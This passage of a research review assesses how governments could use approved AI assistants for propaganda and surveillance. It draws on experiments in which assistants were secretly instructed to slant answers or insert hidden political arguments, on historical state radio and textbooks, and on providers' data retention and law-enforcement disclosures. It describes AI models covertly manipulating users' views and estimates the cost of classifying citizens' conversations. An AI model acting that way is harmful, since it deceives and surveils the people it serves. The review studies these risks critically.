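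The small effect that remained months later suggests that some people had changed their minds, because those who had only told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear would have had little reason to give the same answer again. But an assistant that people use every day could repeat its arguments, and this follow-up can't show whether repetition would stop the effect from fading.

### Hidden argument in everyday use

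All these researchers recruited people to have a persuasive conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested an assistant that had to wait for a chance to persuade.

The researchers built an assistant with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the main experiment. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. This version could raise UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the user was already discussing something related, such as jobs or taxes. Everyone else used an ordinary version, and 632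 of them had one open argument about UBI with a chatbot at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimated that in a vote on a UBI of $1,500 a month, the hidden argument would change 1 vote in 100 and the open conversation 21 in 100. The confidence interval for the hidden argument runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so its effect on votes could be zero. The evidence that it affected answers across the full set of three questions is only slightly stronger.

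The participants don't seem to have been unusually hard to persuade. The open conversation moved them about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100 (0.49 of the 4 steps on a five-point scale), much the same as in the British experiments.

The assistant had trouble finding chances to bring up UBI. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden-argument group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then gave all groups a daily economics story and suggested economic topics to discuss, and the share in the hidden-argument group rose to 60% by the end. The assistant mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of that group's conversations.

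People who used the slanted version rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they trusted it and used it about as much as the others did. Velez and colleagues argue that a company risks losing customers if it slants its assistant. The risk would be smaller in a country where every approved assistant had the same slant and foreign ones were blocked, since dissatisfied users would have no better assistant to switch to.

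The experiment differs from the scenario in other ways. The researchers warned participants that they might see persuasive material, which may have made them more alert to it. They also changed only the system prompt, whereas a determined provider could train a model to persuade. And because they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, the assistant probably had more chances to persuade them than it would in ordinary use.

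### Slant on subjects that users raise

A government would find openings more easily if it slanted the answers to users' own questions. The same researchers tested something closer to this before their main experiment. They paid 4,423 people to discuss social media and mental health with an assistant that had one of two hidden instructions, assigned at random. One version gave a balanced account. The other argued that social media is beneficial, did not volunteer any harms, and steered web searches towards favourable evidence.

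The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the hidden argument about UBI. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10, and about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction it was too small to detect. For at least eight weeks, though, people who had used the favourable version remained less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. A slanted impression of what experts think may therefore last longer than the change in people's general opinion, but the researchers had not registered this test in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main experiment.

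Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, studied decisions as well as opinions. They had 299 American Democrats and Republicans use a version of GPT-3.5 that was secretly liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor and used the assistant's advice to divide money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

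The versions used similar rhetorical techniques but stressed different themes, such as safety and veterans' sacrifices in the conservative version and equality in the liberal one. This is closer to the reframing that Yang and colleagues found in Chinese models than to open propaganda.

In another task, people learned about obscure political topics. Even the neutral version of the assistant moved supporters of both parties to the left on two topics that liberals tend to favour, so an assistant can evidently change opinions without anyone instructing it to.

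About 54% of the people who used a slanted version recognised the slant. The study found no sign that this protected them, but it had so few participants that it could easily have missed some protection. Velez and colleagues cite later research in which models were less persuasive when people thought the models were politically biased. Fisher and colleagues also measured opinions only immediately after the conversations, so the effects they found may have faded as quickly as the others.

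### Slanted help with writing

People may also absorb a slant from an assistant that helps them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had help from GPT-3, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. A hidden instruction made the suggestions favour one side.

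Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

The model was primitive by current standards, but a larger study supports the result. In the two experiments in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), the attitudes of 2,582 participants also moved towards the AI's side, and most participants did not notice. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the work appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026 and that the issues included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes.

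This could matter a good deal for approved assistants because many people use assistants for writing. Nearly half of the users did so in the conversations about Chinese politics that Waight and colleagues examined.

### Why the results differ

The experiments by Velez and colleagues are the easiest to compare, because they used the same pool of participants.

| What the assistant did | Effect, in standard deviations |
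|---|---|
| Argued openly about UBI in one conversation | 0.36 |
| Slanted its answers on a subject the researchers paid people to discuss | 0.17 |
| Slipped arguments about UBI into other conversations (estimate for the people it reached) | 0.07 |
| The same, averaged over everyone with the hidden instruction | 0.03 |

The last two rows suggest that failing to reach people explains only a factor of two in the gap between the hidden and open arguments. Among people it did reach, the hidden argument was still only a fifth as strong as the open one. One likely reason is that it was much shorter, with a median of 54 words about UBI per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument.

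Time also matters, because the researchers measured the effect of the open argument immediately but the effect of the hidden one up to eight weeks after a remark. Among people who had an opening for UBI in the day before the final survey, the hidden argument's effect was 0.10, three times the average. These people may have differed from the rest in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for hidden remarks had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third (an average of 1.9 versus 0.8), but their opinions did not shift more. Both averages are too low for the comparison to show what effect 50 such conversations would have.

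The topic affects how often an assistant has a chance to persuade people and how easily they change their minds. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm views about it and because it fits into conversations about money and work. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on their platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. They also cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in September 2026, in which 0.5% were about elections or voting and almost 6% touched on politics, policy or social issues. A government that wanted to shape views of its policies would therefore have many more chances than one that only wanted to influence a vote.

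Existing opinions probably explain why Trump and Harris supporters moved less than Canadians and Poles, but that comparison is across different countries and candidates. In the UBI experiment, people with stronger views may have moved less after the open argument, but they responded to the hidden one about as much as everyone else.

New facts are probably more persuasive than familiar ones. This would fit the weak results for Trump and Harris, the stronger results for obscure topics, and the general finding that models persuade by supplying information. But none of these experiments varied only how new the facts were.

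All of this suggests that the UBI result understates how much an approved assistant could influence a user who asks something like "How large was last month's protest?" That user has raised the subject, may have no opinion yet, and doesn't know the answer. A slanted answer would reach only those who ask, but it would probably affect them more than a passing remark about UBI.

### What one point means in a close vote

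Suppose 10 million people vote in a referendum. Without any slant, 4.96 million would vote yes and 5.04 million no. The government wants a yes, and every voter uses an approved assistant with a hidden slant. Velez and colleagues always had their assistant argue against the user's own view, so their 1-point result is a better guide to the no voters than to the whole electorate. If 1% of the no voters switch, 50,400 votes move and yes wins by 20,800. If only a third of voters use the assistant, 16,800 votes move and no still wins by 46,400.

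A 1-point effect can decide a very close vote, but only if most voters use the assistant. The true effect could be zero or nearly four times as large.

The result can't simply be multiplied over time, because opinions drift back. If each eight-week period added 1 point and a third of the effect survived from one period to the next, the total would never pass 1.5 points (1 + 1/3 + 1/9 and so on), however long the campaign lasted. If the effect didn't fade at all, the total would reach 6.5 points in a year and 26 in four years. The weekly surveys in the UBI experiment gave no clear sign that the effect was growing.

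About a seventh of the AI's effect remained at the end of the longest follow-up. If that part were permanent and every new period added as much, opinion would keep shifting by almost 1 point a year (6.5/7). This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the people who are easiest to persuade would move first and the arguments would become stale. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small. It is therefore unknown how long even that effect lasts.

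Adding up the effects on separate issues is no safer. An assistant can slant ten subjects only when they come up, and most come up less often than the economy. The same persuadable people may account for much of the change on each issue, and someone who changes their mind about housing may still vote for the same party. Auditors would also have ten chances to notice the slant instead of one.

### Conditions that these experiments did not test

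None of these studies tested people who had no rival source of information. Participants could look things up elsewhere, and in the longer studies they had weeks to hear the other side. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* describes an experiment that showed people content favouring the same candidate on several simulated platforms, including an imitation of X. This tests the effect of agreement between sources, but a short session can't reproduce years in a country where the news and the schools agree as well. If people never hear the other side, a change of opinion might last much longer. They might also learn to distrust every official source, as many have done under governments that control the press. Studies of older state media are a better guide to these effects than any experiment with assistants so far.

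The longest exposure in these experiments was eight weeks. A child who grows up with an approved assistant might use it for ten years and form their first political opinions with its help, so there may be no earlier opinions for it to change.

Another large gap is the effect of leaving information out. Ball and Hackemann distinguish between suppressing information and distorting what users believe, and these experiments mostly tested the second. The favourable assistant in the social media test left out harms but also argued for the benefits, so the researchers can't tell how much the omission contributed. *Playing with the dials of belief* imagines a provider that makes its assistant more soothing in political conversations. Complaints about policing might then become less visible while complaints about taxes remained, even though nobody had argued for a position.

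Testing the effect of omission would require questions about what people know. Researchers could give one group only the police count of a protest and another group both that count and the organisers' count, which is ten times higher, then ask how many people marched and whether the number is disputed. A survey only of support for the government might find no difference between the groups, even though one had never learned of the higher count.

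None of the studies involved users who feared that the state was watching. Fear might weaken the effect by leading some people to avoid political questions, so that they never see the slanted answers. Others might treat the assistant's answer as a guide to what is safe to say and repeat it without believing it. An ordinary survey would record this as persuasion. Researchers would need something like the list experiment that Carter, Carter and Schick used in China, which lets people reveal an opinion without stating it directly.

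## Evidence from earlier state-controlled media

The longest chatbot experiment lasted eight weeks, and its participants could read anything else they liked. Governments have run radio stations and written schoolbooks for much longer, often for people with few other sources of information. Economists have measured some of the effects by comparing groups whose exposure differed because of accidents of geography or timing. For example, distance weakens radio signals and hills block them, so researchers can compare places that could receive a station with similar places that couldn't.

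### German radio before and after the Nazis controlled it

German radio stations mostly avoided political subjects until 1929, when the government began using them to defend itself and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933, and took control of the stations. He had never spoken on the radio before, but did so 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

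*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses the position and power of the transmitters to work out how well each of about 950 districts received the signal, then compares the districts' votes.

| Election | Political content of the radio | Estimated effect on the Nazi vote |
|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | Almost none | None detected |
| September 1930 | For the government | 4.1 points lower (18.2% instead of 22.3%) |
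| March 1933 | For the Nazis | 2.9 points higher (43.9% instead of 41.0%) |

Transmitters stood near large cities, so the comparison depends on adjusting for population, occupations and earlier votes. The reversal is the best evidence that the adjustment worked, because any other feature of districts with good reception would have had to turn voters against the Nazis in 1930 and toward them in 1933. The exact sizes of the effects are less certain, because they are estimates for a Germany without any radio, and every district had at least a few subscribers.

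The 1933 effect may look small for such an intense campaign because only about a quarter of households subscribed to radio, and the poor workers whom the Nazis mainly targeted seldom owned a set.

The history of German radio provides evidence for both sides of the argument about central control of AI. Adena and colleagues conclude that keeping extremists off the air can protect a weak democracy, and the 1930 result supports this. But in the second half of 1932 the government put the regional broadcasters under the Interior Ministry, and a few months later Hitler took over the whole system.

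Once the dictatorship was secure, elections no longer measured opinion, so the researchers measured hostility to Jews instead. Where the radio signal in 1937 was one standard deviation stronger, residents wrote 22% more antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. The authorities also deported 21% more Jews from these places up to 1942, a period when most deportations followed denunciations by local people.

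These averages combine opposite effects in different towns. Among towns with a medieval Jewish community, the researchers treat a pogrom during the Black Death of 1348–1350 as a sign of long-standing antisemitism. In the towns with a pogrom, the effect of radio was about three times the average. In the towns without one, a stronger signal was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters. Attitudes may not last six centuries, but radio also had a larger effect where more people had voted for an extreme nationalist party in 1924.

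The backlash also implies that the broadcasts changed at least some listeners' minds, in one direction or the other. If the broadcasts had only told people that nobody would punish attacks on Jews, they should not have reduced hostility anywhere.

### One independent channel in Russia

In 1999 Russia had one national television channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared the parliamentary election results in places with and without the signal. The channel cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

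This effect is larger than either of the German ones, and it came from adding one rival channel to media that otherwise favoured the government. The result shows the value of a competing voice, but not necessarily a neutral one, because a channel that is independent of the government may still have its own slant. People also already watched this channel, whereas a foreign assistant that few people use for politics would presumably have much less effect.

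### Hate radio in Rwanda

During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which at least 500,000 Tutsis died, the radio station RTLM called on the Hutu majority to exterminate the Tutsi minority. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compares neighbouring villages that had very different radio reception because of Rwanda's hills. It measures participation in the violence by the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted in each village, about 509,000 in all.

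Participation in the Rwandan genocide was 12 to 13% higher where coverage by the radio station RTLM was one standard deviation greater. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 of the perpetrators, or 10%, to the station. Among members of organised militias, the broadcasts added some 6,000 perpetrators in the villages that received them and 16,000 more through the influence of neighbouring villages. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that RTLM persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited others face to face.

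Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that people who could receive a station did not necessarily listen to it. Adena and colleagues could check their signal measure against radio subscriptions, but Yanagizawa-Drott had no such check. In the median village, only a tenth of the area had reception. Danning also found that adding radio reception to the statistical model did not help it predict violence in villages not used to fit it. He notes that most other researchers have struggled to find a significant link.

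The prediction test weakens the case but doesn't settle it, because a factor that caused 10% of the violence could still add little to a forecast for any one village. Another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect, so reception alone does not explain the result. The political scientist Scott Straus raises a different objection, that the messages mattered only within a wider setting of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* calls this plausible and notes that a comparison of villages can't disprove it.

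Even if the 10% figure is right, it measures behaviour, not belief. The broadcasts made clear that the government would not punish killers or protect Tutsi property, which could have led people to join the violence without changing their opinion of Tutsis.

Like an approved provider, RTLM was officially separate from the state but had close ties to senior officials. Listeners trusted it but were suspicious of the government's own station. A private company's assistant may therefore be a more convincing channel for a government than one with a ministry's name on it.

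### New schoolbooks in China

Textbooks are a closer parallel than radio to a government-approved assistant that a child grows up with. China's provinces introduced a new high school curriculum in different years between 2004 and 2010, with politics textbooks that the government had rewritten to shape students' views. For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed students at Peking University and compared those who had just missed the new textbooks with those from the same province who had used them.

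The new textbooks gave students a more favourable view of how China is governed and made them more sceptical of free markets. Evidence that the books changed behaviour was mixed. The students were among the best-informed young people in the country, and the effect on their views outlasted the exams, so ignorance or cramming is a poor explanation. But students have to read their textbooks, and they can use an assistant for years without asking it about politics.

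### Beijing students and the open internet

All these governments controlled what people received. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) tested what happens when people can get around such control. The researchers recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities in late 2015 and set aside the 331 who already had a tool for bypassing the Great Firewall. A random two-thirds of the others got 18 months of free access to a fast tool that normally cost $25 a month.

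Two-thirds of the students, chosen in a separate draw, were encouraged to read foreign news. For the first two months, they received newsletters about foreign outlets. For the next two, they could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding an answer on the front page of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*.

Free access alone had very little effect. Only 55% of the students who received the tool without encouragement ever activated it. Among students who won a free video subscription in the same way, 86% activated it within a week, so the delivery method doesn't explain the low uptake. Active users of the tool spent 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5% of them read foreign news sites regularly, although Chen and Yang couldn't see what they read on social media.

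The newsletters also made hardly any difference, but the quizzes did, and the students kept reading after the quizzes ended. Over the following year, students who had received both access and encouragement spent 3.4 minutes a week longer on the *New York Times* site than those with access alone. This is a substantial difference, since the newspaper's paying American subscribers averaged only about 13 minutes. The students read much more in weeks with a lot of censored news, such as the week of the Panama Papers leak. When the free subscription ended, 23% of them paid to renew it.

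Fear probably wasn't the main reason for the low demand, because a few dollars would hardly have overcome it. Most students also used the tool to view pornography, although they knew that it logged their browsing. A list experiment, the method that revealed hidden opposition to the Communist Party in another survey, found no sign that these students were hiding their views. About 69% declined to say that they completely trusted the central government, whether they were asked directly or through a list that hid their individual answers.

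A better explanation is that students expected to learn little from foreign news. More than 99% knew that China censors the internet, but most seem to have underestimated how much they were missing. Those who read the *Times* for a while came to trust foreign outlets more and domestic ones less. Habit may also have played a part, and the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

### What the students learned and whom they told

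By the end, the encouraged students with access could answer about one more question out of seven on recent censored events. Their trust in the central government was 1.6 points lower on a ten-point scale, and they expected economic growth to be 0.9 percentage points lower. The share who planned to apply to graduate schools abroad rose by 13.5 percentage points from a base of 21%. The students were no more likely to report joining protests.

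Students who received the encouragement but no access barely differed from those who received neither, so the researchers' apparent endorsement of foreign news does not explain these changes. The effects were larger among students who were less informed at the start or had a higher opinion of the government.

Uncensored news did not always make students more accurate. They became slightly too pessimistic about the Chinese stock market and too optimistic about American growth. Foreign media can sometimes help a government. Chen and Yang mention research in which East Germans who could watch Western television became more supportive of their own regime, and another study in which selected foreign articles about life abroad improved Chinese readers' opinion of China.

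Knowledge spread slowly between students. If one student learned of a censored event, a roommate was about 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. In a simulation based on these results, giving every student free access raised the share who knew about the Panama Papers by only 3 points. Adding the encouragement raised the share to 98%, and it stayed above 90% after the free access ended. The simulation assumes no government response, but the government would probably respond if a whole university started reading the *Times*.

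The participants were unusually able students in the capital, and a quarter of them dropped out before the final survey. People with less education might be less curious about foreign news, or they might be more affected by it because they know less to begin with.

### Demand for uncensored answers

If people treat assistants as these students treated the open internet, unblocking ChatGPT in China would at first have little effect on what people know about politics. Many users would ask it for help with code and coursework, and those content with Doubao might not switch.

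A foreign assistant would have one advantage over a foreign newspaper, because someone who already used it for coursework could also ask it about a protest. But an assistant mostly answers the questions it gets, and people can't ask about an event they have never heard of. The front page of the *Times* showed students stories they hadn't known to look for. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang concludes in the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019).

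Censorship is also easier when few people want uncensored information. Roberts (2018) argues in *Censored* that the Chinese government relies heavily on inconvenience, such as slow connections and extra steps, which is enough to deter people who aren't very interested. At the time of the Beijing experiment, only about 5% of urban residents got around the firewall, though some tools for doing so were free. The government could have disrupted these tools far more than it did. Chen and Yang suggest it held back because many businesses depended on them.

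Suddenly blocking a site can increase access to censored information. China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, found that the block drove users to get circumvention tools. These users wanted to keep looking at photographs, but the tools also gave them access to political information. Chen and Yang recount that many of them then visited other blocked sites for the first time.

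A government that followed this logic would let people get used to a good approved assistant before it restricted the foreign ones. Abruptly blocking an assistant that people needed for work would give them a strong reason to learn how to evade the block. An approved assistant that refuses questions gives them a weaker reason to do the same, and one that reframes its answers mostly avoids this risk.

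### Propaganda that people don't believe

A government may benefit from propaganda even when it convinces nobody. Huang (2015) argues in *Propaganda as Signaling* that a state shows its strength by producing a lot of propaganda and making people sit through it. In a survey of Chinese university students, those with more exposure to political education were no more satisfied with the system, but they were more likely to think the government was good at keeping control and less willing to take part in dissent.

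That survey shows a correlation, which may arise because obedient students pay more attention in political classes. Huang's later experiments, in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), give firmer support. Crude propaganda lowered people's opinion of the government but made them less willing to protest.

This fits Kuran's theory, in which people who dislike a government stay quiet while it looks secure. It also means that a test of persuasion could miss part of an approved assistant's effect. If every assistant in a country praises the leader in the same absurd phrases, users may conclude that no company dares do otherwise. The signal would be weaker than a parade or a front page, though, because each user sees only a private answer.

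### The sceptical case

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, thinks people greatly overestimate the power of propaganda. *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) argues that humans evolved to check what others tell them against their own beliefs and the speaker's motives, so mass persuasion mostly fails unless it tells people what they already think. Danning cites earlier work by Mercier that makes the same case, along with several studies in which propaganda persuaded only people already disposed to agree. The German backlash is some of the best evidence for this view.

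The Beijing experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that people accept only messages they already agree with, because foreign news had its largest effects on students who had favoured the government. The schoolbooks also changed the views of well-informed students. A sceptic could reply that the Beijing students behaved as careful people should, because they had good reasons to believe what they read.

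If people trust sources that have proved reliable, as that reply holds, an assistant that is right about medicine and grammar every day may earn more trust than a state newspaper ever did. People also need other information to check a claim against. The Beijing students knew about censorship but still couldn't correct for it, because they couldn't tell which facts were missing. Mercier's argument therefore applies much better to implausible claims than to omissions.

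Small effects can also matter, and not only in close elections. In Rwanda a few persuaded leaders may have recruited many others.

### How far the evidence applies to assistants

No study has tested whether these results apply to AI assistants, so the comparisons here are inferences. The strongest similarity is in why people start using the channel. Germans bought radios for concerts and sport, and Rwandans liked RTLM for its music and gossip, so political messages reached people who had not sought them out. People likewise adopt assistants for work and homework. A government that controls the provider could also change an assistant's answers as quickly as the Nazis changed the broadcasts.

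A broadcaster chooses the subject, while an assistant usually waits for the user to raise it. Hitler could speak to everyone who had left the radio on. In the experiment with hidden arguments about a basic income, the assistant seldom had a chance to make them. An assistant may therefore have less effect than radio did on people who rarely ask about politics.

Private answers are also a poor way to mobilise a crowd. RTLM's listeners knew that their neighbours were hearing the same call, and much of the militia violence spread from one village to the next.

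An assistant might do better than radio at avoiding a backlash. The Nazis had to broadcast the same antisemitic programmes to sympathetic and hostile towns. An assistant with a record of a user's views could give the official line to people likely to accept it and a bland answer to everyone else. The chatbot experiments on tailoring did not test whether a persuader gains by withholding its message from hostile users.

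The effects of approved assistants will be harder to measure than those of radio, because an app reaches every phone in a country at about the same time, while hills blocked radio signals in some areas. Schools may offer the best opportunity. If a government introduced an approved assistant in some provinces a few years before others, as China did with its textbooks, researchers could compare students who had just missed it with those who grew up using it.

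## Assistants as a means of surveillance

The provider of an AI assistant receives every question users ask, often with their reasons for asking, whereas a radio station learns nothing about its listeners from its own broadcasts. A government that could read records of these conversations could identify users who doubt its account of events. There is much better evidence about what authorities can legally demand than about how often they use conversations to find political opponents.

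### What a conversation reveals

A search for "protest permit rules" could come from an organiser, a student or a police officer. But a user might tell an assistant, "I'm a nurse and I want to start a march about pay, but my manager's brother is in the police. Can you draft a message to my colleagues?" This reveals the user's job, plan and fear. The log also keeps the draft, even if the user decides not to send it.

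Memory makes assistants more useful for surveillance because a provider can combine details from conversations months apart. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) argues that a company gains power over users by remembering their shared history much better than users do. In one example, a customer disputes a decision and the company quotes old conversations that the customer can't check. The paper is theoretical and has no data. Many assistants also let users reread and delete their chats, which reduces the company's advantage.

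People confide in assistants much as they would in a professional. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in July 2025 that conversations with ChatGPT lack the legal privilege that covers talks with a lawyer or therapist, according to SOFX's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Used in Lawsuits, OpenAI CEO Warns* (2025).

### Traits that users don't state

Models can also work out facts that a person never mentions. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for traits such as location, income and sex, but not political views. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human readers. Human readers had also supplied the answers used for scoring, so the test covered only traits that a careful person could infer.

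Removing names from a log may not protect the people in it. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could match pseudonymous profiles to other profiles of the same people, such as accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn pages. When set so that 90% of its matches were correct, the method identified up to 68% of the people, while older methods identified almost none. These people had written a lot in public, and a user with a few short chats would be harder to identify.

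Classifying a country's messages would be cheap. Suppose a small model costs 10 cents per million tokens (words or parts of words), and each message and the instructions for classifying it total 300 tokens. Classifying a billion messages would then cost $30,000.

Accuracy is a bigger problem than cost, because the people a government is looking for are rare. Suppose an assistant has 10 million users and 1,000 of them are organising protests. A classifier that catches 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce 900 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones. A court would want much better evidence, but a government that only wanted a list of people to watch might accept this error rate, and it could shorten the list by running a more expensive model on the flagged accounts.

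Attempts to build automated surveillance systems can fail. According to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*, Russia's security service, the FSB, commissioned software to scan the news, identify opposition figures and forecast protests, but the contractor never got it to work. That software was meant to read published articles, whereas an AI assistant provider with all its users' conversations in one database would have an easier task.

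### What American providers keep and disclose

A provider can hand over only the data it has kept. OpenAI normally erases deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days. In 2025, however, a court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright lawsuit ordered the company to preserve users' conversations indefinitely, including deleted ones. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says that this duty ended on September 26, 2025, although in October the newspaper was still demanding that the company keep some data from April to September. The newspaper wanted evidence about copyright, not users' politics, but the order shows that a provider may have to keep conversations its users have deleted.

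American police generally need a warrant to read conversations with AI assistants. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that both prompts and answers count as the contents of communications under the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law. Federal agents seem to agree, since they have obtained warrants for records from both OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or its equivalent for content. xAI's is vaguer and mentions subpoenas, which usually don't need a judge's approval.

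*DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data* (Brewster, 2025) reported the first known federal warrant to OpenAI. An undercover agent had been chatting with the administrator of several child-abuse sites, who described using ChatGPT and shared some of the prompts and answers. The agent didn't know who the administrator was, so DHS used the warrant to request information about the account that had entered two specific prompts. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet of data.

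*Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) considers this warrant properly limited because only one person was likely to have received those exact answers. The worry is that later demands will be broader. If OpenAI can find the account behind a prompt, it can probably list every account that entered a similar one, such as everyone who asked where a protest would start. Police already make such "reverse" demands of search engines. Similar requests for everyone who had been near a particular place grew to more than a quarter of all warrants Google received in the United States, before Google changed how it stored location data and could no longer answer them.

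The published numbers are small but growing fast. The table combines OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025 and the latest figures from its *Trust & transparency* page with figures from Anthropic. Content means prompts and answers, while non-content data includes names and email addresses.

| Company and period | Requests for content | Requests for non-content data | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
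| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI for content rose elevenfold in 18 months, but 146 requests is still only about one for every 8 million weekly users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content, covering 84 accounts, and to one of the ten emergency requests. These small numbers are strong evidence against routine mass access through such requests.

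The counts don't cover everything. American companies can report national security demands only in broad ranges, and Anthropic's figure for 2024 is "0-99". A single request can also cover many accounts, and a request for non-content data can be enough to identify a critic whose words are already public. The digital rights group EFF reports that the immigration agency ICE sent almost 500 administrative subpoenas to Meta, Google and Twitter between 2018 and 2020, and that ICE has withdrawn some after users or companies challenged them. None of those cases involved an assistant.

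The authorities receive far more information through providers' reports than through government requests. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports of child sexual abuse on to police. That is more than 800 for every government request for content. American law requires companies to report such material when they find it but doesn't require them to search for it.

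AI providers use software to flag users' conversations, and staff review some of them. This can expose a government as well as its critics. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister and to edit status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI used these conversations to uncover a large effort to suppress dissent.

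### Identity, logs and reporting in China

Chinese law makes it easier to connect a conversation with a person. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months and to give technical help to the police and state security agencies. Online services must verify users' real identities before letting them post or send messages. Assistants commonly ask users to register with a mobile number, which in China is tied to an identity document.

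The 2023 Interim Measures, under which assistants get approval, contain some privacy protections. Providers may not collect unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keep or share records that identify users. But if a provider finds that someone is using its assistant for illegal activity, it must warn or restrict the user, save the records and report the matter to the authorities.

OpenAI follows similar steps when it finds a user planning violence. The main difference is what counts as a reason to report someone. Illegal activity in China can include inciting subversion, a charge that courts have used against peaceful critics. Chinese companies are also much less able to refuse a demand or challenge it in an independent court.

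There are no public counts like OpenAI's for Chinese assistants, so it is unknown how often they lead the police to a user. The law is good evidence that the police could find out who asked Doubao about a banned protest, but not that they regularly do so. Because there are more than 700 million users, the police couldn't follow up more than a tiny share of sensitive questions.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

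The case for letting authorities see some conversations is strongest when lives are at stake. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June but hadn't told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government. Software had flagged the account, and staff reviewed it to decide whether to ban the user and whether to call the police. They banned the user but found no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, which was then the threshold for a referral. After the attack, OpenAI discovered that the shooter had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

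OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria before the letter. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company will consider a referral, and mental health specialists help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the account if it found it today. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that OpenAI would also recheck older cases under the new criteria, but the company didn't confirm this to BetaKit, according to *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

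Nobody can know whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack. But a person had already looked at the conversations and judged them serious enough for a ban, so a referral would have required no extra surveillance. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* used the case to argue that Canada should regulate assistants immediately and not leave such decisions to companies.

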